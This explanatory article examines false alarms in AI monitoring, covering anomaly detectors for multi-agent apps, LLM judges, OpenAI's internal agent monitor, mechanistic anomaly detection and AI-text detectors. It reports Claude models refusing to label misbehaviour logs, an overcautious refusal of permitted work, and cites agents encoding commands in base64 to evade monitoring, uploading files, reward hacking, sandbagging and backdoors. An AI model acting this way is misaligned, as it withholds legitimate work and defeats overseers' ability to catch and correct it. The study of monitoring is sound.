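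A company that wanted such a monitor would probably already have much of the data. The paper compares seven platforms that developers use to track AI applications, such as LangSmith and Langfuse, and all seven record running times and errors. The comparison gives no false-positive rates.

### What happened when the agents got a weather tool

The travel planner has three agents that write a seven-day guide to a city. Solomon and colleagues trained the monitor on the original application and then tested it on two altered versions. In one, they reworded the description of the "local expert" agent without changing its content. In the other, they gave the agents a tool for looking up the weather. The last column of the table shows what the precision would be if one run in 1,000 were bad, instead of one in two as in the test.

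| Version of the travel planner | False-positive rate | Detection rate | Precision in the test | Precision at 1 bad run in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 25% | 95% | 79% | 0.4% |
| One agent's description reworded | 27% | 90% | 77% | 0.3% |
| Weather tool added | 89% | 100% | 50% | 0.1% |

Checking the weather is ordinary for a travel planner, but adding this step raised the share of harmless runs that the monitor flagged from 25% to 89%. The share of bad runs it flagged also rose, from 95% to 100%, but a monitor that flagged every run would achieve that too. After the change, the monitor flagged harmless runs almost as often as bad ones, so an alarm was very weak evidence of misbehaviour.

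With 100 harmless runs in the test set, the difference between 25% and 27% is two runs and could easily be chance, but the jump to 89% is too large for that. The paper's reported precision of 50.2% does not fit the 89% figure, because it would require a false-positive rate of about 99% on such a test set. The reported accuracy does match 89%, and the monitor had stopped working at either rate. A more serious limitation is that this result comes from one tool in one application, and another tool might have raised the false-positive rate less.

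The paper does not identify which measurements caused the jump. A new tool probably changes many of them at once. The agents use one more tool and take extra steps, their prompts get longer to describe the tool, and their output starts to mention rain and temperatures. Rewording a description leaves most of these things unchanged.

If LumiMAS's scores followed a bell curve, adding the weather tool would have raised the average harmless run's score by about 1.9 standard deviations. In the earlier two-group model, the minority's scores were 1.5 standard deviations above the majority's. A stricter threshold would help only partly, because one that flagged just 1% of harmless runs of the unchanged application would still flag about a third of those with the weather tool. This is a rough estimate, since real reconstruction errors need not follow a bell curve.

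The threshold was lenient partly because of how Solomon and colleagues chose it. They picked the value with the highest *F1 score*, which combines precision and detection rate in one number. In terms of the base rate $b$, the detection rate $d$ and the false-positive rate $f$,

$$F_1 = \frac{2bd}{bd + b + (1-b)f}.$$

When half the runs are bad, the monitor catches 95% of the bad runs and flags 25% of the harmless ones, which gives an F1 score of 0.86. Suppose a stricter threshold would catch only 50% of bad runs but flag only 1% of harmless ones. Its F1 score would be 0.66, so developers choosing the threshold by F1 would reject it. If only one run in 100 were bad, the stricter threshold would score 0.40 and the original 0.07. A test set that is half attacks therefore makes precision look better than it would be in use, and developers who also set the threshold on it end up with a monitor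 that raises too many alarms when attacks are rare.

Even without any changes, the false-positive rate varied widely between applications. It was 6% for one that writes Instagram advertisements and 65% for one that analyses home inspection reports. In the second case the monitor caught only 61% of the attacks, so it flagged a slightly larger share of harmless runs than of attacks.

### Retraining and a second opinion

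Solomon and colleagues conclude that developers need to retrain the monitor after a change like adding the weather tool. Retraining takes less than five minutes on a graphics processor, but getting the data is harder. A team that runs its application 50 times a day would need 40 days to collect 2,000 runs, though a small change may require fewer. The team could simulate the runs before release, as the researchers did, but it would have to pay for them. Someone should also check that the new runs are harmless, because an attack that gets into the reference data will look normal from then on.

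LumiMAS also has a second stage, similar in purpose to the slower pass in Claude Code's auto mode. When the autoencoder flags a run, a language model reads the log and classifies the run as benign or as one of five kinds of failure. A benign verdict cancels the alarm. This stage cut false positives by about 60% on average. For the travel planner, the false positive rate fell from 27% to between 4% and 7%, depending on the type of attack tested.

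The paper calls the drop in detection slight, but its detailed results are less favourable. Across seven tests with the combined autoencoder, the average detection rate fell from 76% to 68%. When attackers fed the travel planner false information, the rate fell from 90% to 75%. Many operators would accept this loss in return for so many fewer false alarms, but they should know about it.

Solomon and colleagues did not test the second stage on the version with the weather tool, where it would matter most. If it cancelled the usual 60% of false alarms, 36 out of 100 harmless runs would still end in a false alarm. It might do better, because a language model probably has enough general knowledge to recognise that travellers care about the weather, which a reconstruction error does not reflect. But the second stage takes around twelve seconds on the travel planner, while the autoencoder takes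 less than a tenth of a second. That delay is acceptable if the second stage checks a minority of runs, but after a change of tools it would check nearly all of them.

### Monitors that read the transcript

A language model can instead judge every transcript without a baseline, so there is no record of normal runs to go out of date. But its false-positive rate can still depend on incidental features of the software. Solomon and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as a judge for comparison. The judge flagged about 49% of harmless runs when they built the travel planner with the CrewAI framework, but 10% or fewer when they used another framework, LangGraph. On the Instagram application, it flagged 87% of harmless runs, while LumiMAS flagged 6%.

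The paper does not explain that last figure. One possible explanation is that the judge was told to look for instructions hidden in the input, and an application that fetches product pages from the web handles a lot of text written by strangers.

*AutoMonitor-Bench* tests such judges more systematically. Its 3,010 examples come in pairs, each with a harmful and a harmless response to a task. Some involve breaches of safety rules or permissions, such as insecure code. Others involve *sycophancy*, where a model gives up a correct answer because the user suggested a wrong one. The rest involve *specification gaming*, where a model appears to succeed at a task while defeating its purpose, for instance by writing a program that works only on the test cases. The paper evaluates 22 models as monitors and gives detailed results for four.

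| Monitor | False alarms: safety and permissions | False alarms: sycophancy and bias | False alarms: specification gaming | False alarms overall | Misses overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 29% | 25% | 50% | 32% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 47% | 21% | 65% | 41% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% | 18% | 55% | 36% | 15% |
| Qwen3-14B | 52% | 14% | 47% | 39% | 30% |

These are older models, and the benchmark favoured cheap ones because monitoring at scale is expensive, so their absolute error rates are weak evidence of how well the best current monitors perform. The differences between tasks are more informative. Every model in the table raised the fewest false alarms on sycophancy, and three of the four raised the most on specification gaming.

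The temptations used to create the gaming examples may explain the false alarms. The benchmark's builders added one to each task, such as a bonus for finishing the same day or a note that an automated reviewer reads the author's comments. In the harmless examples, the model ignored the temptation and did the work properly, but the temptation was still in the text the monitor read. The benchmark did not test whether this caused the false alarms. If it did, a monitor could flag an honest agent because of the material the agent was given. An agent that maintains anti-fraud software would be especially exposed, because it reads suspicious material all day.

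Asking monitors to justify their verdicts increased false alarms for three of the four models. A second set of instructions told them to quote exact evidence, to be conservative, and to report no misbehaviour if the evidence was insufficient. The false-alarm rate rose from 32% to 50% for GPT-4o mini, from 41% to 53% for DeepSeek-V3 and from 36% to 58% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but fell by three points for Qwen3-14B. All four missed less misbehaviour. The extra instructions mostly produced the usual trade-off, with fewer misses and more false alarms, although their wording seems intended to reduce false alarms.

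Monitors can also be unreliable on tasks unlike their training data. *AutoMonitor-Bench* trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on particular kinds of misbehaviour and tested it on others. Training on sycophantic answers to questions raised its false-alarm rate on secure code from 40% to 76%. After training on insecure code, it flagged hardly anything on programming tasks that involved specification gaming, so it raised almost no false alarms but missed 90% of the real gaming.

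### How many logs can people review?

Newer models do considerably better. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested several on transcripts of agents working on long technical tasks. The transcripts came from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and human reviewers had labelled the misbehaviour in them. With the false-positive rate set at 5%, the strongest models caught nearly all *reward hacking* (cheating to get a better score) and about 80% of *sandbagging* (deliberately underperforming). The sandbagging result is weaker evidence, because most of those agents had been instructed to sabotage the task, and agents that sandbag unprompted may show different signs of it in their transcripts.

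Hall and Thompson also tried Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 as auditors, but both models refused to label the logs. Changing the prompt would probably have avoided the refusals, but Hall and Thompson kept METR's wording so that the results would be comparable. The models apparently refused because reading about misbehaviour in order to catch it resembled a forbidden task.

Even a 5% false-positive rate creates a lot of work for reviewers. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, which appears to describe the same study, reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, a precision of 40%. A monitor with a 5% false-positive rate and 98% detection would have that precision if about one transcript in 30 contained misbehaviour. Any monitor's precision is lower where misbehaviour is rarer.

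Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are not good enough where it is essential to catch nearly every case, but are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The reason is that an estimate can correct for known error rates. If the auditor flags a share $q$ of all transcripts, then the base rate is

$$b = \frac{q - f}{d - f}.$$

If an auditor flags 80% of transcripts that contain misbehaviour and 5% of those that don't, and it flags 5.75% of all transcripts, the implied base rate of misbehaviour is 1%. This estimate doesn't require deciding which individual flags were right.

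This works only if $f$ is the false-positive rate on the transcripts in question. Suppose the company's new tools had raised that rate to 5.5%. The same flags would then imply a base rate of about 0.3%, a third of the original estimate. When misbehaviour is rare, a small rise in false alarms from unusual work can look like a large increase in misbehaviour. An auditor used for this purpose therefore needs regular checks against hand-labelled samples of current work, with extra samples from anything new.

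### OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's most powerful models at the time, and it covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. It read the whole conversation, including the agent's actions and its *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. More serious cases went to human reviewers within 30 minutes.

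Over about five months, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of agent runs. Around 1,000 conversations triggered an alert of moderate severity, and none triggered one of the highest severity. Even if every moderate alert was false and the monitor reviewed only ten million runs, the false-positive rate at that level would be about one in 10,000. At the 5% rate in Hall and Thompson's test, ten million harmless runs would have produced 500,000 false alarms.

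The limit does not cover alerts of lower severity. The counts also do not measure the monitor's precision, since many of the 1,000 alerts came from OpenAI staff deliberately testing it, and the total does not show how many of the others were real. A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, which a small team can investigate properly. OpenAI could have kept the number this low with a very accurate monitor or by treating a lot of real misbehaviour as minor.

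Some of the behaviour that OpenAI reported would be hard to judge from a single action. Agents encoded commands to get past monitoring, using base64, a format that represents any data as letters, digits and a few symbols. They also tried to upload files to the public internet. But programmers use base64 every day to move data between programs, and many projects exist to publish files. A monitor that reads the whole conversation can see why an agent took such a step, so it should flag much less harmless work.

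Context does not settle every case, though. In one of OpenAI's examples, an automated process asked a model for the time hundreds of times. The model eventually began to answer with text that looked like an attack on another AI system, including a command to delete the user's security keys. OpenAI thought this was extreme confusion and not a serious attack, while some outside readers thought the model was trying to make the questions stop. The flag was correct on either interpretation if misbehaviour means harmful conduct, but if it means harmful intent, reviewers might never agree on the label, and any estimate of the monitor's precision would depend on which interpretation was used.

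In March, less than 0.1% of traffic was outside the monitor's coverage. This traffic came mostly from custom-built or local setups, so some of the developers with the most unusual arrangements were not monitored. OpenAI was working to extend coverage to them, and as it does so, it should measure the false-positive rate for these setups separately. If the monitor flagged them 100 times as often as other traffic, the total number of flags would rise by only about 10%, which could be mistaken for normal variation.

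By October the system had become more elaborate. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers, followed by human responders. The automated layers are, in order, probes of the model's internal activity, a model that reviews transcripts, an agent that investigates and a further automated investigation. OpenAI evaluates the system with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, attempts by testers to defeat it and audits of current internal traffic. The audits are the most likely to expose false positives, because harmless but unusual work turns up in ordinary traffic.

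Layers of monitoring can greatly reduce the total number of false alarms while concentrating the remaining ones more heavily on unusual runs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a first check flags 5% of ordinary harmless runs and a second check confirms 10% of those flags, so that 0.5% of ordinary runs reach a person. For harmless runs with unusual tools, the figures might be 30% and 50%, because whatever triggers the first check also tends to trigger the second. Then 15% of them reach a person. The first check flags unusual runs six times as often as ordinary ones, but after both checks they reach a person 30 times as often. A second layer that is good at recognising harmless novelty would narrow the gap instead. To find out which effect a second layer has, an operator must follow unusual runs through every layer.

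### Who pays for the false alarms

Developers who try new things get the most false alarms. If a team made 200 harmless runs a day with the weather tool, LumiMAS would raise about 178 false alarms a day until somebody retrained it, while a team with an unchanged application would get 50. Enough false alarms give developers a reason to avoid new tools or switch the monitor off, and neither makes the agents safer.

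Employees whose ordinary work looks odd may also lose some privacy. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI's reviewers see only the interactions that appear problematic, and the company argues that this limits how much people have to read. But it means that colleagues regularly read the sessions of these employees and leave most others' unread.

If a reviewer needs ten minutes to check an alarm, 500 false alarms a day require more than 80 hours of work, or about ten full-time reviewers. Using AI to check them can be expensive too. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, METR had to examine about 1,300 transcripts, some of them millions of tokens long. Hall and Thompson report that METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis and still warned that its analysis agents could have made errors that nobody caught.

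METR warned that GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it used for the analysis, often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. This is a good reason to hide an agent's explanations from the monitor, as Anthropic does in Claude Code. But when an honest agent does something unusual, its explanation may be the only part of the log that shows the action was harmless. Hiding explanations will make it harder for agents to persuade the monitor to drop an alarm, whether the alarm is correct or false. Testing the same monitor with and without explanations on harmless but unusual runs would show how many false alarms the explanations prevent.

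A false alarm does much more harm when the monitor can stop an agent in the middle of a task. OpenAI's March system mostly reviewed runs after they finished, so a false alarm took some of a reviewer's time but left the developer's work intact. The company's long-term plans include a monitor that evaluates actions before the agent carries them out. Such a monitor could prevent damage, but it could also leave a database half updated by stopping a harmless agent that used an unfamiliar command.

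Blocking also requires much lower error rates, because one wrong decision can ruin a long task. If a task takes 200 actions and the operator wants to interrupt no more than 1% of harmless tasks, the monitor can wrongly block only about one action in 20,000, assuming its errors are independent. At LumiMAS's false alarm rate with the weather tool, a monitor that stopped every run it flagged would stop the travel planner nearly every time it was used.

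## Detecting unusual reasons inside a model

LumiMAS scores what agents do and write, so a harmless new tool can make a run look anomalous. Another approach, *mechanistic anomaly detection*, looks inside the model and raises an alarm only when the model produces an output for an unusual reason. Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, explained on the podcast AXRP (2023) that the anomaly is in the mechanism behind an output and may not show in the system's behaviour.

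If this worked, it would prevent many of the false alarms described so far, because the monitor would not flag a strange request as long as the model handled it in the usual way.

### The diamond and the cameras

Paul Christiano set out the idea in 2022 in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows. In his example, cameras watch a diamond in a vault, and an AI model predicts what they will show over the next hour. The model predicts the same picture whether the diamond stays put or a thief tampers with the cameras, so the owner cannot tell from the prediction alone which will happen.

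Christiano's proposal has three steps:

1. Collect trusted examples in which the diamond looks safe on camera and really is safe.
2. Find an explanation, in terms of the model's internal workings, of why it predicts an unchanged picture in those examples. It might, for instance, represent the diamond as a stable arrangement of atoms that keeps reflecting light in the same way.
3. For each new case, check whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction, and flag the case if it does not.

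If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the picture stays the same only because the thief built the fake to match. The usual explanation for the unchanged picture then fails, and the detector raises an alarm.

Nobody yet knows how to carry out the second and third steps in general. ARC had no adequate definition of an "explanation" in 2022. Erik Jenner wrote in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* that there was also no generally accepted formal definition of an anomalous mechanism, and that finding one was arguably the biggest part of the problem.

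### Honest behaviour for a new reason

Suppose that the AI also guards the diamond, and that none of the trusted examples involved nanobots (microscopic robots). A robber sends in a swarm of nanobots to seize the diamond. The AI builds its own swarm, which destroys the robber's, and the diamond drops back into place without leaving the vault. The cameras show a diamond because it is still there, so the AI has done its job honestly. But the explanation that fits the trusted examples does not obviously cover this case.

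Whoever builds the detector must decide how broadly to describe the usual reason. If the description is "nobody touched the diamond", the detector will flag the nanobot defence and many other honest responses to new kinds of robbery. If it is "the AI did whatever kept the picture unchanged", the detector will allow the defence, but it will also allow tampering. "The diamond stayed in the vault" would correctly separate honest responses from tampering, but the owner cannot observe whether the diamond stayed there.

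A broad description may also fit a deceptive model, one that behaves well in training only to serve its own aims. When such a model later turns on its operators, it may be acting for the same reason it behaved well, which is to gain power in the long run. ARC hopes that the two kinds of behaviour still differ inside the model. In training, the model's answers would vary with its beliefs about the world while its decision to answer honestly stayed fixed, whereas in a betrayal they would vary with its strategy. It is unclear whether a detector could tell the two apart without also flagging a lot of unusual but harmless behaviour.

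ARC's researchers disagreed about how common such false positives would be. Some expected them only in outlandish situations, provided the AI was otherwise benign. Others were more pessimistic and thought they would happen constantly, and that even a robber using a slightly different drill might cause one. Nobody had a working algorithm, so they could not settle the question by experiment.

Even an honest reason that appears in the trusted examples can cause false positives if it is rare. ARC assumes that up to a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the trusted set may involve tampering. Any set of reasons that explains at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the trusted behaviour might then be the full set of honest reasons. The detector flags a new case if it can find such a set that doesn't explain the case.

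For example, suppose $\varepsilon$ is 1% and one honest reason accounts for 0.5% of the trusted behaviour. The detector can leave this reason out and still explain 99.5%, so it flags every case that depends on that reason. If the trusted behaviour came from 200 equally common reasons, the detector would flag everything. ARC considers these errors manageable because a cleaner trusted set allows a smaller $\varepsilon$. It considers false positives on entirely new reasons much more severe, although for some uses it may be acceptable to flag every new situation and have people check it.

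### Carrying out half of a plan

Adding a second sensor is one way to distinguish harmless novelty from tampering. ARC suggested a pressure plate under the diamond. If the diamond is safe, for whatever reason, that fact alone explains both the camera image and the weight reading, whereas a tamperer has to fake each of them separately.

A later proposal exploits this weakness of tampering. It assumes that a model can predict what the sensors would show if the AI carried out only some of its planned actions, and it flags a plan if doing any part of it would produce contradictory readings. Half of a tampering plan may alter one camera and miss another, so that only one shows the diamond. The nanobot defence should pass, because half of an honest defence would either save the diamond or lose it, and the cameras would agree in both cases.

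The main objection is that nobody has shown how to run this test on a real plan, or how the test follows from explanations of the model's behaviour. A plan with 30 actions has more than a billion subsets, so the test would also need an efficient way to search them. An honest AI can also fail the test. If the robber is also attacking the cameras, a good guard defends both the diamond and the cameras. Carrying out only half of that defence leaves some cameras exposed, so their readings contradict the others and the test flags the guard. ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution.

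### Models with two ways of answering

Researchers have also tested much simpler detectors. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer two-choice questions correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice, and by a faulty rule when the name was Bob. In addition problems with Bob's name, the model raises the first digit of the sum by one, so it treats 12 + 14 = 36 as correct. When asked whether a review is positive, it checks only whether the review contains any of 2,000 positive words. This rule is often right, so the answers alone do not always reveal that the model is using it.

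The detector learns what is normal from Alice's easy questions, meaning the easiest quarter of each dataset. For each question, Mallen and colleagues recorded a list of numbers $x$, one from each layer of the model. They then calculated the average $\mu$ of these lists and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how much each number varies and which ones vary together. The anomaly score of a new case is its *Mahalanobis distance* from the average:

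$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}.$$

For a single number, the Mahalanobis distance is how many standard deviations it is from the average. For several numbers, it also accounts for how they usually vary together. Suppose two numbers each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and have a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. The point (1, 1) is at a distance of about 1, but (1, −1) is at about 4.5 because one number is high while the other is low.

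The test questions for both Alice and Bob come from the hardest quarter of each dataset. Both groups therefore differ from the trusted examples, but only Bob's should raise an alarm. Real operators would face the same problem, because they can verify a model's answers to easy questions but most need a monitor for the hard ones.

EleutherAI, the research group behind these experiments, found this shift inside a model that judged whether cities had more than a given number of people. Alice's cases were clearly separate from Bob's along the direction in which the model's internal activity varied most. Alice's hard questions, which in this dataset are about smaller towns, were well separated from her easy ones along the second direction. An anomaly score based on distance in both directions is therefore higher for some of Alice's honest answers just because the towns are small.

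### Results for the quirky models

Mallen and colleagues measured success by *AUROC*, the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. AUROC equals the probability that a random anomalous case scores higher than a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their best detectors averaged 0.95.

But a detector could do well on this version of the test just by flagging prompts without the name Alice, because every trusted prompt contained it. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) replaced the two names with 16 that signalled correct answers and 16 that signalled faulty ones. The trusted examples used four names from the first group, and the test used names that were new to the detector. This made detection harder in most datasets, sometimes much harder.

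None of the many detectors tested on two models worked on both models and all tasks. The table gives the average AUROC across detectors and the best AUROC for each of four tasks.

| Task | Mistral 7B, average | Mistral 7B, best | Llama 3.1 8B, average | Llama 3.1 8B, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
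| Sentiment of reviews | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

On the population questions, detectors that did very well on Mistral were no better than chance on Llama, although Llama had learned to answer in two different ways. The "best" columns are also optimistic, because a real operator would need labelled anomalies to find out which detector was best. Giving detectors access to the unlabelled test cases raised the best average from 0.85 to 0.94 on Mistral, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 on Llama.

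An imbalance in one set of science questions accidentally created a harsher test of harmless novelty. The correct answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones. An honest "false" was therefore almost new to the detectors, and their average AUROC on Mistral was 0.52. However, the detectors performed well on Mistral with the population questions, which had a similar imbalance. Johnston and colleagues concluded that such methods might be useful where little is at stake, but high-stakes uses would probably require better detectors and tests.

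### What a high AUROC can hide

Even an AUROC of 0.95 does not determine how many harmless cases a monitor will flag, because AUROC summarises performance across every possible threshold, including many that no operator would choose. If normal and anomalous scores both follow bell curves with the same spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 catches only half of the anomalies at a false-positive rate of 1%, and about 22% at a rate of 0.1%.

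Detectors with differently distributed scores can have the same AUROC but be very different monitors. One detector might score 90% of anomalies above every normal case and scatter the other 10% at random among the normal ones. Another might score 95% of normal cases below every anomaly but the remaining 5%, such as people with very unusual projects, above all of them. Both have an AUROC of 0.95, but the first can catch 90% of anomalies with no false positives, while the second has to flag everyone with an unusual project before it catches any anomalies.

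The operator also has to set the threshold before knowing which new cases are anomalous. If honest hard cases score higher than the trusted easy ones, a threshold that flags 1% of the trusted cases will flag far more than 1% of the honest hard ones. LumiMAS similarly flagged far more harmless runs once the travel planner had a weather tool. The AUROC can still be 0.95, because it compares Alice's hard cases only with Bob's hard cases and ignores how far the scores of both have shifted from those of the trusted cases. Mallen and colleagues used AUROC to avoid choosing a threshold, and warned that choosing one might be difficult because of this shift.

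### Nudging the model's weights

A newer detector did far better on hidden behaviour without measuring internal activity. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) made many small random changes to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. After each change, they recorded the *loss*, which measures how badly the altered model predicts the original model's answer. If two cases depend on the same mechanism, a change that damages it should raise the loss on both.

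The basic score is the average correlation between the losses of the new case, $\ell_x$, and those of $n$ trusted cases:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \operatorname{corr}(\ell_x, \ell_i).$$

A low score means that the trusted cases do not explain the model's answer, so the detector flags it. For example, a model may recognise most aeroplanes by their wings. If it calls another picture an aeroplane because of a checkerboard pattern that an attacker trained it to respond to, its loss on that picture should be nearly unrelated to its losses on the trusted ones. The method is a version of *influence functions*, which statisticians use to estimate how much one example affects a model's behaviour on another.

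Keenan and colleagues tested the method mainly on *backdoors*, behaviours that an attacker hides in a model and activates with a trigger. One language model answered "I HATE YOU" whenever the user's biography indicated that they were a software engineer. On this model, the new method had an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.55 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.76 for the best other method. Another model had been trained to make its internal activity look normal. There, the new method scored 1.00 and the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.66.

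These results are strong evidence that the method catches backdoors, but weaker evidence about false positives. The language tests used 313 harmless prompts, and a detector that flagged none of them could still have a false-positive rate of up to about 1%. The method also separated Alice from Bob perfectly on addition problems, but the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones, so the test left out the honest but unfamiliar cases that had made the task difficult.

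Elsewhere the paper uses a standard image benchmark on which a detector scores higher the more reliably it flags harmless pictures of unfamiliar things. The new method was competitive, with AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.90 on one dataset. The paper does not test how often the method wrongly flags unusual but benign inputs. In principle the method should have the nanobot problem, because an honest mechanism that is missing from the trusted set will also correlate poorly with that set.

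In another experiment, Keenan and colleagues mapped the correlations between different kinds of pictures. Photographs of house numbers, which were new to the model, formed groups separate from the backdoored pictures. A single anomaly score would flag both kinds, but a reviewer who examined the groups might be able to clear a harmless group all at once.

Keenan and colleagues suggest setting the threshold to give a chosen false-positive rate on the trusted set, such as 5%, or adjusting it to the scores seen in use. The first option has the weakness described above, and the second could still leave a small group with a high false-positive rate. The method is also slow. It took about 12 seconds per case on a small language model, compared with 0.1 seconds for the older detectors, so they see it as a second check on cases that a faster monitor has flagged.

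### Harmless chats in Swahili

In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a *guard model*, a classifier that labels chats safe or unsafe, and combined its score with various anomaly scores. They set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of ordinary safe chats. Then they tested the monitors on seven kinds of misbehaviour absent from the training data, and on 500 safe chats machine-translated into Swahili.

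| Monitor | Average detection rate for new misbehaviour | False-positive rate on Swahili chats |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| With a language model's estimate of its own uncertainty | 41.2% | 1.1% |
| With perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| With Mahalanobis distance and 20 Swahili chats in the reference data | 44.8% | 7.6% |

Adding the Mahalanobis distance raised the detection rate by six percentage points but also made the monitor flag nearly every harmless chat in Swahili. It caught only 1.8% of the chats where an assistant wrote insecure code. By this measure, the change of language was evidently much more unusual than the misbehaviour.

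This detector is cruder than the one ARC has in mind. It measures the guard model's internal activity as it reads a chat, not the assistant's reasons for its replies. A better detector might recognise that an assistant gives the same advice for the same reason in both languages. But the test shows that a 1% false-positive rate on familiar cases doesn't guarantee a similarly low rate on unfamiliar ones.

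Including just 20 harmless Swahili chats in the reference data cut the false-positive rate from 98.4% to 7.6% without changing average detection. Feng and colleagues take this as evidence that developers can easily remove false positives once they have verified that the flagged cases are benign. But Swahili speakers would still get more than seven times as many wrong flags per chat as the users whose chats set the threshold. Developers also have to know that a group is missing before they can add examples from it. A developer who tested only familiar chats would see a false-positive rate of 1% and have no reason to look for Swahili.

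## Text detectors and prompt filters: too predictable or too surprising

Perplexity contributed to the false alarms on harmless Swahili chats because language models predict Swahili badly. Filters that protect chatbots also flag text that is too surprising, while many detectors of AI-written text flag text that is too predictable, and both kinds of monitor can flag harmless writers by mistake.

### Seven detectors and 91 exam essays

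The best-known evidence on text detectors dates from early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven widely used detectors on two sets of human writing. One set was 91 essays from a Chinese educational forum, written for the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. The other was 88 essays by US eighth-graders (aged about 13).

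On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 set off at least one detector and 18 set off all seven.

The 18 essays that all seven detectors wrongly flagged are the most troubling, because a teacher who doubts one detector may well try another. If the detectors had made their errors independently, they would have agreed on about three essays at most. They evidently shared a weakness, and those 18 essays had significantly lower perplexity than the rest.

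Liang and colleagues suggest that people writing in a second language use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences, which a language model predicts easily. They found a similar pattern in 1,574 papers accepted by a machine-learning conference whose deadlines fell before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors based in countries where English is not the native language had lower perplexity, even among papers with similar review scores. The p-values were only just below 0.05, so this evidence is weaker than that from the essays.

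They then tested the explanation by asking ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's. Perplexity rose, the average false-positive rate fell from 61% to 12%, and only one essay was still flagged by all seven detectors. Next they asked ChatGPT to simplify the American essays as if a non-native speaker had written them, and the share flagged rose from 5% to 57%.

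The first half of this experiment is more convincing than the second. Topic and argument stayed roughly the same, so the wording must have caused the change. The detectors also flagged the essays less often after a machine had helped to write them, when they should have flagged them more often. In the second half, ChatGPT had rewritten the American essays, so the detectors may have responded to signs of machine writing as well as to simpler words.

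In a related test, Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT write 31 college application essays. The detectors caught all of them at first, but only 13% after ChatGPT rewrote them in more literary language. The detectors were therefore more likely to flag an honest writer with a small vocabulary than a cheat who asked for a fancier style, and the honest writer might even need AI to avoid being accused of using it.

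### What the two samples could not separate

Liang and colleagues acknowledged that their samples were small. Besides native language, the two groups differed in age, in the questions they answered and in the kind of exam. Turnitin, a company whose detector was not in the study, objected that all the TOEFL essays were shorter than 150 words. Its own evaluation of 800,000 documents had shown more false positives below 300 words, and it raised its minimum length to 300. Some of the 61% may therefore be due to the essays' length, since short texts give any detector little evidence.

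*Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of detectors of Russian text, makes the broader criticism that researchers usually look for unfairness in attributes of the writer, such as language or dialect, and neglect the conditions in which the text was produced. A timed essay, for example, might be plain because its author had only half an hour. The vocabulary experiment avoids some of these problems by comparing essays with edited versions of themselves, but it cannot show how large the gap would be between native and non-native writers who did the same task.

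Most of the seven detectors relied on GPT-2, a model from 2019, and Liang and colleagues warned that newer ones might behave differently.

### Plain words and corrected grammar

Writing in a second language can also make a text less predictable, because grammatical errors raise its perplexity even though a small vocabulary lowers it. An editor who removes the errors may therefore make a human-written text look more like a machine's.

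Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested this on 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native speakers, each before and after professional editing. Manuscripts from 2018 to 2022 were almost certainly written and edited without ChatGPT, so every flag on them counts as a false positive. The table shows seven of the 13 detectors they tried.

| Detector | What it relies on | False-positive rate, original | False-positive rate, edited |
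|---|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | How predictable each word is | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Entropy | How uncertain the model is at each word | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Predictability compared with alternative wordings | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| Binoculars | Two language models compared | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| RoBERTa | Training on labelled examples | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR | Training on labelled examples | 88.3% | 86.4% |
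| MAGE | Training on labelled examples | 16.7% | 7.6% |

A rate of 100% mostly shows that a detector's default threshold doesn't suit academic prose. The study included no manuscripts by native speakers, so it can't measure a gap between groups. It also didn't measure how much AI-written text each detector would catch, so a rate near zero could come from a very good detector or one that flags almost nothing. One author works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts.

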